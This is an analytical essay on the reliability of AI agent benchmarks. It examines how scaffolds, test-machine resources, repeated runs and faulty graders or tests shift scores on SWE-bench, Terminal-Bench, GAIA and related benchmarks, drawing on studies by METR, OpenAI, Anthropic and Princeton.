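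*SWE-Together* (2026) turns recorded sessions between people and coding agents into tasks with fixed environments. A simulated user follows the original user's intentions and steps in only under conditions taken from the recorded session. The requests can develop over time, as they did in the original session, while every agent starts from the same code. However, the benchmark includes only sessions its builders can reproduce locally, which probably excludes much work that depends on a company's internal systems.

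These arguments justify preparing an environment to measure a skill, but not treating the score as a success rate for a job in which the agent must also do the preparation. Hua and Lian propose that benchmark developers report how they selected their materials and, where resources allow, test how much scores change when someone else builds the environment. AgentBench, GAIA and SWE-bench don't include a measurement of that change.

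Companies can also try to narrow the gap by making real jobs more like the test. A manager can attach the right documents, keep a working container ready, and add a sentence about what the software should do once the bug is fixed. Kim and colleagues found that only 5% of real requests include the desired behaviour of a fix or the reason for a new feature, so adding that sentence may be the easiest improvement. But it moves some of the work back to the person who hoped to delegate it, and a score from a prepared environment doesn't include that person's time.

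## Effects of the agent's tools, the test machine and repeated runs

Two teams can test the same model on the same tasks and get different scores. They may have given it different tools or run it on machines with different amounts of memory, or one team may have had a lucky run. Any of these effects can be larger than the gaps between leading models on a leaderboard.

### Following the format and solving the task

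In the original AgentBench, a program had to read each action out of the model's text, and a single badly formatted or forbidden action could end the run. The score therefore combined two abilities:

success rate = P(no format or action error) × P(task solved if there is no such error)

On average, the models succeeded in 13.0% of database runs, and 53.3% of runs ended in format errors, so the models solved about 28% of the runs without format errors (13.0 ÷ 46.7). The same calculation gives about 36% for the household tasks, where 64.1% of runs ended on a forbidden action. Eliminating these errors would probably not have raised the average success rates to 28% and 36%, because the models that made them most often were probably also worse at the tasks.

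Small weaknesses add up over a long run. A hypothetical model that formats each turn correctly 97% of the time would finish an eight-turn run without a formatting error only 78% of the time.

The 2025 function-calling version uses structured requests instead of free text. This interface is closer to what agents use in practice, because developers now train most models to produce such requests and commercial agents rely on them. Producing them is still a separate skill, though, and models that predate this training may lack it.

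Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, measured the effect of changing the interface. They split seven existing benchmarks, including AgentBench, into instructions, tools and environments, and kept each benchmark's own rules for success. They then ran all the tasks through one scaffold that called tools and handled errors the same way throughout. The project covers 15 models and more than 400,000 runs. The table compares AgentBench's original scores with those under the shared scaffold for two models from 2023 or earlier, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-70B.

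| AgentBench environment | GPT-3.5-Turbo, original | GPT-3.5-Turbo, shared scaffold | Llama-2-70B, original | Llama-2-70B, shared scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 36.7 | 63.3 | 13.0 | 55.5 |
| Knowledge graph | 25.9 | 58.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Card game | 33.7 | 26.9 | 21.3 | 0.6 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 10.5 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 7.8 |
| Web shopping | 64.1 | 56.5 | 5.6 | 54.9 |
| Web browsing | 20.0 | 24.3 | 19.0 | 0.0 |

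The database result is the easiest to interpret, because Zhu and colleagues didn't change what the tools did or how success was judged in that test. GPT-3.5-Turbo gained 26.6 points, and the researchers concluded from its transcripts that most of the gain came from fewer replies that the program couldn't read.

The shared scaffold helped Llama-2-70B with shopping but hurt it in web browsing. Its original shopping score was very low, but under the shared scaffold it came within two points of GPT-3.5-Turbo. It still needed 21 steps per task, compared with about four for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and over 15 times as much input text, which would have added to the cost of using it. Its web browsing score fell to zero. Llama-2-70B had no training in calling tools, so it had to follow instructions in the prompt to write its requests in JSON, a strict data format, and one mistake can spoil the rest of a run.

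Scores on the other benchmarks also moved in both directions. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 23.8 points on airline tasks, 35.5 on retail tasks and 11.1 on telecom tasks. GPT-4.1-mini gained 20.4 points on the same telecom tasks. On the retail tasks of the older τ-bench, GPT-4o originally scored higher than GPT-3.5-Turbo, 61.2% to 20.0%, but under the shared scaffold it scored lower, 28.7% to 55.7%.

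The shared scaffold probably suited GPT-4o badly, so the result doesn't show that GPT-3.5-Turbo is better at customer service. Zhu and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o's wordier replies could delay its tool calls or cause format mismatches. Using the same scaffold for every model isn't necessarily fair, so they describe theirs as a stated test condition, not as a way to remove the scaffold's influence.

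Their comparison takes the original scores from the benchmarks' own publications, so a provider may have updated a model between the two measurements. Several parts of the scaffold also changed at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed outside the database tasks. But a change of more than 30 points in either direction is too large to dismiss, and the transcripts suggest a plausible cause.

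### Scaffolds built for one benchmark

Benchmark scores often come from scaffolds designed for that benchmark. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, led by Princeton, is the largest attempt to find out how much this helps. Its team ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. The team also searched earlier work and found that only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of these models with the same scaffold.

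Their evaluation harness accepts any agent that a short piece of Python code can start. It spreads the tasks over hundreds of virtual machines, which cuts evaluation time from weeks to hours, and records every model call and its cost. Because the harness keeps the agent's code separate from the benchmark's, the team could change the scaffold without changing anything else.

The researchers planned to compare a specialised scaffold with a general one on three benchmarks. The general scaffold used the same tools and prompts on every benchmark. A data leak invalidated the specialised scaffold on the customer-service benchmark, which left two comparisons. Each has 12 pairs of results, including some from the same model run at different levels of reasoning effort (the amount of text a model may write to itself before acting).

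On a small subset of SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Agent, a scaffold with its own commands for editing code, beat the general scaffold in 11 of the 12 pairs. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents have to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code, the specialised scaffold won 9 of 12. If each pair were an independent coin toss, 11 or more wins would happen about 0.3% of the time and nine or more about 7%. The SWE-bench result is therefore much stronger evidence of a real difference between scaffolds, although pairs that share a model aren't independent. The general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 pairs.

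On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, the best scaffold depended on the model. Claude models did better with Browser-Use, which controls the browser through software commands, and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. Running the full benchmark cost $1,577 for Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use and $171 for GPT-5 with SeeAct, though their scores were only two percentage points apart.

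The interaction between model and scaffold is even clearer on GAIA. The Princeton team's *GAIA Benchmark* page lists results for several models run once with the general scaffold and once with Open Deep Research, which is made for searching the web.

| Model | General scaffold | Open Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning | 64.2% | 35.8% |
| o4-mini, high reasoning | 54.5% | 55.8% |
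| o4-mini, low reasoning | 58.2% | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.4% | 28.5% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat o4-mini at high reasoning by almost 10 points with the general scaffold but lost to it by 20 with Open Deep Research. The benefit of extra reasoning also seems to depend on the scaffold, since o4-mini did better at the high setting only with Open Deep Research. These are single runs on 165 questions, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Across all benchmarks, higher reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of the 36 cases compared.

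The general scaffold won most of these GAIA comparisons, contrary to the pattern on SWE-bench and CORE-Bench. Part of its lead may be spurious. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that the team later audited the agent and found that it could reach GAIA's stored answers. They also found faults that lowered scores. One missing line of code made the agent fail every task that came with an Excel (.xlsx) file, so no model could have answered a question like GAIA's about fast-food sales, even if it could add up a spreadsheet correctly.

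Faults of this kind seem to be common. The team used a language model to search 1,634 transcripts from three of the nine benchmarks. In roughly 40% of the failed tasks, the agent met at least one obstacle from the scaffold or the environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Not every obstacle caused the failure, so removing them through better engineering could have prevented at most about 40% of the failures.

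Sometimes the scaffold and the benchmark give the agent contradictory instructions. AssistantBench, a web research benchmark, instructs the agent to return an empty answer if it can't find the information. The scaffold instructed it to always return an answer and to report any failure in a separate field. Some models then explained in the answer field why they had no answer, and the grader marked the explanation as wrong. This lowered their scores, although many employers would want an agent to report that it couldn't find an answer.

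A company that connects a model to its own scaffold can't correct for these effects by subtracting a standard amount from the published score, because they vary by model and can raise or lower the score. The company can't safely rely on the ranking either, at least when two models are within 10 or 20 points of each other. It would learn more by using the ranking to choose the top few models, then running each one several times in the company's scaffold on past jobs with known outcomes.

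A company that buys a complete product is in a better position, because its supplier has already chosen the scaffold. It needs a score for that model and scaffold together. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page reports scores for models paired with named agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. These scores don't show which developer has the better model, since one may have put more effort into its scaffold. Zhu and colleagues' shared scaffold gives a better comparison of models, but no customer will use it, so its results are a poorer guide to what a customer will get.

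### Memory, time limits and faulty machines

A coding agent runs the software it writes, so its score can depend on the test machine as well as the model. When engineers at the AI company Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, their scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that up to 6% of the tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

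Each Terminal-Bench task has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container that amount but shut it down as soon as it used more, so a brief peak in memory use could end a run that was going well. The official leaderboard uses a different provider, which lets containers briefly exceed the recommended amount.

The engineers then ran the benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same.

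| Resources | Tasks lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Raising memory to as much as three times the recommended amount prevented crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the runs that had crashed were going to fail anyway. Beyond that level, success rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6 points, so fewer crashes can't explain all of the rise. With more memory, the agent could also try approaches that had been impossible before, such as installing large packages or running demanding tests.

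The memory limit can favour one model over another on a Terminal-Bench task that involves fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some models begin by installing the usual Python packages for data science. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which works under either limit.

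Neither limit is correct in general. A model that installs heavy packages may do well on a large cloud machine and badly on an old laptop that is already running a browser and a video call. A benchmark score is most relevant to users whose machines resemble the test machine, but few published scores come with enough detail to check the resemblance.

SWE-bench is less sensitive. Anthropic's engineers varied the memory on 227 of its problems, with ten runs of each, and found that five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. A small effect is expected, since most SWE-bench tasks need little memory. However, it is larger than the gaps between the best recent scores on SWE-bench Verified, which run from 95.0% to 96.0%. Those scores are therefore not a sound basis for ranking the models unless the machines are known to have been the same. Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead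 below 3 points on such benchmarks unless the testers have documented and matched their settings.

There is less evidence on time limits. Anthropic's engineers report that they matter in some configurations, but give no figures. The engineers also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because the service that runs the model responds more slowly when it is busy. They haven't measured this. If they are right, an agent working on a correct solution can fail because slow responses leave it too little time to finish.

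Benchmarks differ widely in how much time they allow. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 10 minutes per GAIA question, whereas people typically need between 6 and 17. For version 4.0, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench followed Anthropic's method of running the tasks with far more resources than necessary and then choosing limits that didn't affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which frontier models rarely or never reach, although Claude Sonnet 5 occasionally ran out of time. It used 21.6 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on its leaderboard run, while Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. That difference matters to a company with a deadline or a budget, but the success rate mostly doesn't reflect it when the time limit is generous.

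Faults in the test itself can also lower scores. Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 tasks for version 2.1. Pass rates rose most on tasks where agents had failed because outside software had changed, the resources didn't fit the task or the instructions were wrong. Several tasks that no agent had solved became solvable, so faults in the test had been what made them difficult.

Some tasks never produce a result. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of difficulties with its infrastructure. If a model solved 70% of the 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the missing 23 it would have solved.

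Even the model may change from one test to the next. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* notes that some providers replace a model without announcing it and keep the same name. Services that resell access to many models may also deliver versions with different numerical precision under one name. A customer who tests a model therefore can't be certain of getting the same one a few months later.

### The best run and the typical run

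A benchmark score changes from run to run even with the same set-up. Models normally choose each word with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. At temperature zero, the model should always choose the most likely word, but tiny rounding differences remain, partly because a server groups its calculations differently depending on how busy it is. One different word early in a run can lead an agent to open a different file or visit a different website.

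Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of three models and two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified tasks. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which benchmark run they used. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. With a standard deviation of 1.5, two identical agents that each run the benchmark once will differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues therefore warn that a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

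Scores are noisy, and reporting only the best run, as GAIA's creators do for their own entries on the Hugging Face leaderboard, also biases them above what someone who deploys the agent will typically get. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of five runs will on average be about 1.7 points above the mean, and the best of ten about 2.3 points above it.

A few points matter little to a company that has a weekly report to produce. It cares more about whether the agent will succeed every week. The usual measure of this is pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all of *k* runs of the same task succeed. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

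pass^k = p^k

An agent that produces a weekly report correctly 90% of the time has a 0.9⁸, or about 43%, chance of getting through eight weeks without a failure. This is pass^k, the chance that all *k* runs succeed, with *k* = 8. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, so it rises with every extra attempt. For the same agent, it is above 99.9% after four runs. Pass@k is the right measure when results are easy to check, for instance when a programmer has reliable tests and can discard failed attempts. Pass^k is more relevant when nobody checks the result.

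The 43% figure is based on the agent having the same 90% chance of success on every task. An agent can also score 90% by always solving nine tasks out of ten and never solving the tenth. If the report is one of the nine, that agent will get it right every week. Both agents have the same benchmark score, so only repeated runs of each task can distinguish them.

Rabanser and colleagues did this on GAIA. They gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, five attempts at each of the 165 public questions. All the models used the same scaffold, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The researchers define outcome consistency as follows, where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded on a task and *T* is the number of tasks:

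outcome consistency = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

A task that the agent solves in all five runs, or in none, contributes 1. A task with one success or one failure contributes 0.36, and a task that splits three to two contributes 0.04. In an early version of the paper, an error in this formula gave every task with mixed results a zero, which made agents look more erratic than they were. The published figures use the corrected formula.

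On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, outcome consistency ranges from 0.58 to 0.84. These values are hard to interpret on their own, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The least accurate agent (12.9%) is as consistent as the most accurate (79.2%). But an agent's consistency and accuracy together limit how many questions it can have solved in all five runs. The last column of the table gives these limits, assuming that the accuracy is the average of the same five runs.

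| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Questions solved in all five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 79.2% | 0.84 | Between 59% and 74% |
| 68.5% | 0.84 | Between 48% and 64% |
| 62.8% | 0.60 | Between 13% and 48% |
| 12.9% | 0.84 | At most 8% |

The share of questions that the most accurate agent solved every time was between 59% and 74%. This is below its accuracy of 79.2% but well above the 31% expected if every attempt at every question had an independent 79.2% chance of success, so its failures are concentrated on particular questions. The agents with 68.5% and 62.8% accuracy differ by only about 6 points, but the number of questions solved every time was at least about as high for the more consistent one as for the other, and possibly several times as high.

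Accuracy on GAIA has risen much faster than reliability. The researchers calculate reliability as an average of consistency, robustness (how well an agent performs under changed conditions) and predictability (how well its confidence matches its results). GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but, according to Princeton, no more reliable. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can approach a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs.

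In the robustness tests, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed at random in a fifth of calls. Accuracy fell further when GPT-4o reworded the questions as a hurried user might type them, with abbreviations and typing errors. Some agents lost up to a third of their accuracy. The agent that scored 68.5% on the original questions kept 77% of that, which would be about 53%.

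This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues' finding that casual language made no consistent difference on SWE-bench, but the difference between the tasks may explain it. A coding agent can check its understanding of a request against the code, whereas Rabanser and colleagues point out that a GAIA agent that misreads a question may pursue a completely different search. The rewriting was also imperfect. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and one of its rewritten versions names Paris, which makes the question easier. Other rewrites may have made questions harder by dropping details.

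An agent that is right every time is also consistent, so one can fairly object that models will become reliable as they improve, without separate work on reliability. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but reply that agents are still far from it on realistic tasks. The objection has become stronger on older benchmarks. Claude Opus 5's 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified is an average over five trials. Even if the 4% of tasks that failed in each trial were always different ones, they would add up to only 20%, so the model must have solved at least 80% of the tasks in all five trials.

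Harder tasks leave more room for inconsistency. Toloka, a company that sells data for training and testing AI, has its own benchmark of routine business tasks in seven fields. In Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, the best model, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, succeeded in all five attempts on 52% of tasks. This is weaker evidence than Princeton's because Toloka designed the test and stands to profit from demand for more testing. The percentage can also be low because many tasks are too hard for the model, not because its results vary.

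Inconsistency would do less harm if agents could identify which of their answers were doubtful. Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each GAIA question. Recent models have become better at estimating how often they are right overall, but not at identifying which questions they got wrong. For the most accurate agent, a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A user who checked only low-confidence answers would miss many of the errors.

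How much an agent's unreliability matters depends on whether someone reviews its work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues observe that coding assistants became popular despite their uneven reliability because a programmer reviews what they write. The same 90% success rate that makes an assistant useful could be unacceptable for an agent that issues refunds without supervision, but the GAIA score is the same for both uses.

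## Whether passing the grader means the work is usable

Repeated runs show how often an agent passes, but the grader that counts the passes can be wrong in two ways. It can accept work that nobody would use, which makes the score too high, or reject work that people would gladly have used, which makes it too low. Let *U* be the share of tasks on which the agent's work is usable, *a* the share of its unusable work that the grader accepts, and *r* the share of its usable work that the grader rejects. Then:

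score = U × (1 − r) + (1 − U) × a

Suppose an agent does usable work on half its tasks, and the grader accepts 30% of the unusable work and rejects 10% of the usable work (all three figures are invented). The agent's score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 60%, which is 10 points higher than the share of its work that is usable. Readers can't work out that share from the score alone. Someone has to judge the same work again by a better standard, which usually means paying experts to read it.

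### Patches that pass the tests but not review

Maintainers decide whether a patch goes into an open-source project, so they are the natural second judges for SWE-bench. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study in which four active maintainers took on that role. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. These are three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified and supply 95 of its 500 issues. Agents pass the tests on those 95 about as often as on the full set.

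The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests from AI agents and 47 gold patches, the human fixes the projects had originally merged. The AI patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood before the fix, and didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written it. The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub much as they would any other, and either accepted it or requested changes. They also gave the main reason for any rejection and estimated how far the patch had got towards being mergeable, from 0% to 100%. Nobody had asked the agents to write proper tests, so the maintainers ignored missing ones, which favoured the agents.

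Of the 296 AI patches, 265 had passed SWE-bench's tests. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests, and the 31 that failed served as a small check on that assumption.

The gold patches were there to show how strict or erratic the reviewers were. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, although their own projects had merged every one. Most of the rejected ones can't have been far off, since the gold patches as a group averaged 90% of the way to mergeable. Even an agent as good as the original developers would therefore fall well short of 100%, so METR rescaled the results:

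normalised merge rate = share of issues with a mergeable AI patch ÷ share of gold patches accepted

If maintainers would merge an agent's patches for 34% of the issues, its normalised rate is 50%, which is 34% divided by the 68% merge rate for gold patches. The test scores don't need this correction because every gold patch passes the tests.

The normalised merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7). Without normalisation, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, these gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of the issues and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after normalisation. METR says that roughly half of the test-passing patches were unmergeable even after the adjustment. By the formula above, SWE-bench's tests accepted about 45% of the work that maintainers would have rejected (34.9 ÷ 77.3, without normalisation).

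The raw gap describes how the patches would fare on first submission, while the normalised gap compares them with human work judged by the same reviewers. Normalisation assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI patch as a good human one, which may not be exactly true. A maintainer could have recognised a gold patch from the project's history, which would raise the 68% and make the agents look worse by comparison.

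The maintainers rejected some test-passing patches because they were verbose or ignored the project's standards, and others because they broke code elsewhere in the project or failed to fix the issue properly. Tests can't be expected to catch bad style, but they are meant to catch the other two problems. According to Brand and Denain, the tests probably missed them because SWE-bench Verified runs only the tests in the test files that the human developer changed. Earlier research found patches that pass those tests but fail others in the project's test suite, and even the full suite can miss a new bug.

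The mix of reasons for rejection differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches didn't solve the issue. With Claude Opus 4, many issues moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 passed about as many tests as the best of Anthropic's models, but was substantially weaker than them on quality.

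METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a person takes to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Reviewed patches that passed the tests | Time horizon according to the tests | Time horizon according to maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
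| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second when graded by the tests and joint last when graded by the maintainers, so the choice of grader might affect the models' ranking as well as their scores. I would not rely on the individual numbers, though.

Few tasks in SWE-bench Verified are very short or very long, so METR had to extrapolate. It treats only the large overall gap as robust.

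The evidence that merge rates are rising more slowly than test scores is weak. The estimated difference is 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. It shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release. In scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than test scores. The evidence that merge rates are lower than test scores is stronger, because the gap appears in all three projects. It is 18.3 points in scikit-learn, 23.3 in Sphinx and 43.1 in pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so pytest's larger gap could be due to either a strict reviewer or the project itself.

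METR doesn't claim that agents are incapable of mergeable work. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after the first review, and METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. It also doesn't claim that benchmarks are uninformative or that people should stop using them to compare models. The reviews were somewhat artificial, with old issues and none of the automatic checks that normally run on a pull request. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the study doesn't show how maintainers would treat patches from the models of late 2026.

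A smaller study from August 2025 suggests how much work a rejected patch leaves. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 issues from two large projects in its earlier trial of developers' productivity, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. One issue asked for a function that shortens text without splitting an emoji stored as several characters. The human fixes took an average of 1.3 hours and changed an average of over 500 lines, compared with about 17 lines in the later study.

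The agent passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's pull requests, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, three had formatting or similar faults, and one had an error in its core function. Formatting faults were about as common among the passing patches as among the failing ones. The staff estimated that repairing a passing patch would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original job took.

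Four patches are far too few to establish a rate, and METR calls the repair times very rough. If those times are close to right, a patch that nobody would merge could still save a developer up to two-thirds of the work, minus the time spent finding out what is wrong with it. Both projects also have unusually high standards, so a company that wants a script for internal use might accept code that the projects' maintainers would reject.

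### Correct patches that fail the tests

Graders also reject usable work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they found. The reviewers concluded that 59.4% of the problems had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable person or model.

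In 35.5% of the audited problems, OpenAI found what it calls narrow tests, which require details of the human solution that a correct fix doesn't need. Another 18.8% had what it calls wide tests, which check for behaviour that isn't in the task description. Another 5.1% had other faults.

The problem pylint-4551 has a narrow test. Pylint includes Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a Python program. A user reported that Pyreverse ignored type hints, the notes in code that state what kind of value a variable holds. When the code marked a value as text but gave it an empty default, the user wanted the diagram to show "a : String". The human developer's fix added a new function called `get_annotation`.

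The test file imports `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. If an agent puts the same logic in a function called `read_type_hint`, the diagram will be correct. But Python won't find `get_annotation`, so it will stop with an import error before running any test in the file, and the agent will score zero.

The problem sympy-18199 has a wide test. SymPy is a library for symbolic mathematics, and its function `nthroot_mod` takes three whole numbers and solves

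xⁿ ≡ a (mod p)

which means finding every *x* for which xⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. If *a* is a multiple of *p*, then *x* = 0 is always a solution, but the function missed it. The issue gives the example *a* = 17 × 17, *n* = 5 and *p* = 17. Dividing 289 by 17 leaves no remainder, and neither does dividing 0⁵, so the function should have returned 0.

An agent can fix this by checking whether *a* is divisible by *p* and adding 0 to the solutions. But the human pull request resolved three issues and also made the function work when *p* is not prime. The tests cover all three issues, while the task description includes only the missing zero. OpenAI's models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

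The 59.4% applies only to the hard problems that OpenAI selected. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. The 362 problems that OpenAI did not select are less likely to have this kind of fault, because o3 solved them consistently, which shows that their tests can be passed. Those tests could still be too lenient, which an audit of failures would not reveal.

Brand and Denain had made their estimate of 5% to 10% eight months earlier. They started from 85 issues that none of the top five leaderboard entries had solved, inspected 40 of them and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave about 6% of the benchmark, and extending it to issues that only one or two entries had solved gave 10%. They meant their strict criteria to produce an upper limit, so OpenAI's higher figure conflicts with theirs. OpenAI reviewed more problems and had more reviewers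 for each, which favours its estimate. But it also counted problems that a fault makes only "extremely difficult", which a lucky or well-informed agent can still pass.

An independent audit supports OpenAI's two examples but not necessarily its total. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, that inspected the tasks of 168 benchmarks. Without access to OpenAI's post, the agent flagged pylint-4551 and sympy-18199 as seriously faulty. From the task files alone, it found major faults in 21 of the 500 Verified problems and minor ones in another 36, together about 11%. On the benchmarks where the researchers also gave it records of agents' attempts, it generally found more major faults with the records than without them. People checked 25 of the major faults it found in Verified with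 these records and fully confirmed 92% of them. Leaving out the flagged tasks raised average performance on Verified by 9.9%.

METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The sample is small enough that the true rate could be as high as about 19%, and METR did not choose the patches at random. The result may not conflict with OpenAI's audit, because OpenAI counted problems whose tests can reject a correct fix, while METR counted valid patches that the tests did reject. If an agent writes a bad patch for a problem with a flawed test, the flaw doesn't lower its score.

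OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February and urged other developers to do the same. Its reasons were that some tests were faulty and that the models it probed could reproduce details of some problems or their fixes from memory. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

### The same faults in SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July, after five months. Its paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

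In this audit, an automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Two separate reviews followed. In one, agents ran tests and searched each project's code to see whether a developer could have worked out the missing requirements, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each flagged task and formed a view before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

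Models can pass some broken tasks. A model that scores 80.3% has passed about 587 tasks, but the agents counted only 531 sound tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105. In some of these, the model may have guessed or already known a requirement that the instructions left out. In others, the tests may have checked too little of the requested feature, which raises scores by letting incomplete fixes pass. The engineers judged such weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

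The audit probably undercounts lenient tests. A failure gives an auditor an error message to investigate, but an incomplete patch that passes looks the same as a good one until someone reads it. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study that looked for insufficient tests directly and found them in 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro both have these faults because their tests come from pull requests. OpenAI explains that developers write those tests to check a particular change, often after a long discussion with the maintainers, so they have no reason to allow for every other correct solution. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models, which would give up some of SWE-bench's original appeal as a collection of real work.

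A benchmark's maintainers can also repair it, as Terminal-Bench's did with version 2.1. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes the audit that proposed the fixes for the maintainers to review. One requirement was that a known correct solution pass reliably within the benchmark's own limits. The repairs make new scores more trustworthy, but the new scores aren't directly comparable with those from the old version.

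### Short answers in GAIA

GAIA checks only whether an agent's final answer matches a stored one. One of its Level 1 questions asks for the actual enrolment in a clinical trial on *H. pylori* in acne patients, as listed on a US government health website. The stored answer is 90, and an agent that happened to find that number in the wrong trial would still get full credit. A doctor using the figure would need a link to the page and would want to know that 90 is the actual enrolment, not the planned one.

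Mialon and colleagues recognised this. They wrote that a useful assistant would cite its sources or keep the most trustworthy one, and that both are difficult to grade. Different steps can lead to the same answer, so the grader can't simply compare an agent's steps with a stored list. They left grading the steps to future work and suggested that people or models could do it, since checking steps is often faster when the answer is already known.

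Some of the stored answers are also wrong. In *GAIA-Verified*, the Hugging Face user anivenu audited the 165 public questions in July 2026, kept 147 and corrected the stored answers to nine of those. The nine make up 5.5% of the public set. If the 18 dropped questions were all faulty too, the total is 16%. Most of the faults came from changed web pages or the wording of the question rather than from annotators' mistakes. Two stored answers include an article such as "the", which GAIA's instructions forbid. The grader doesn't remove articles, so a model that follows the instructions will fail both questions.

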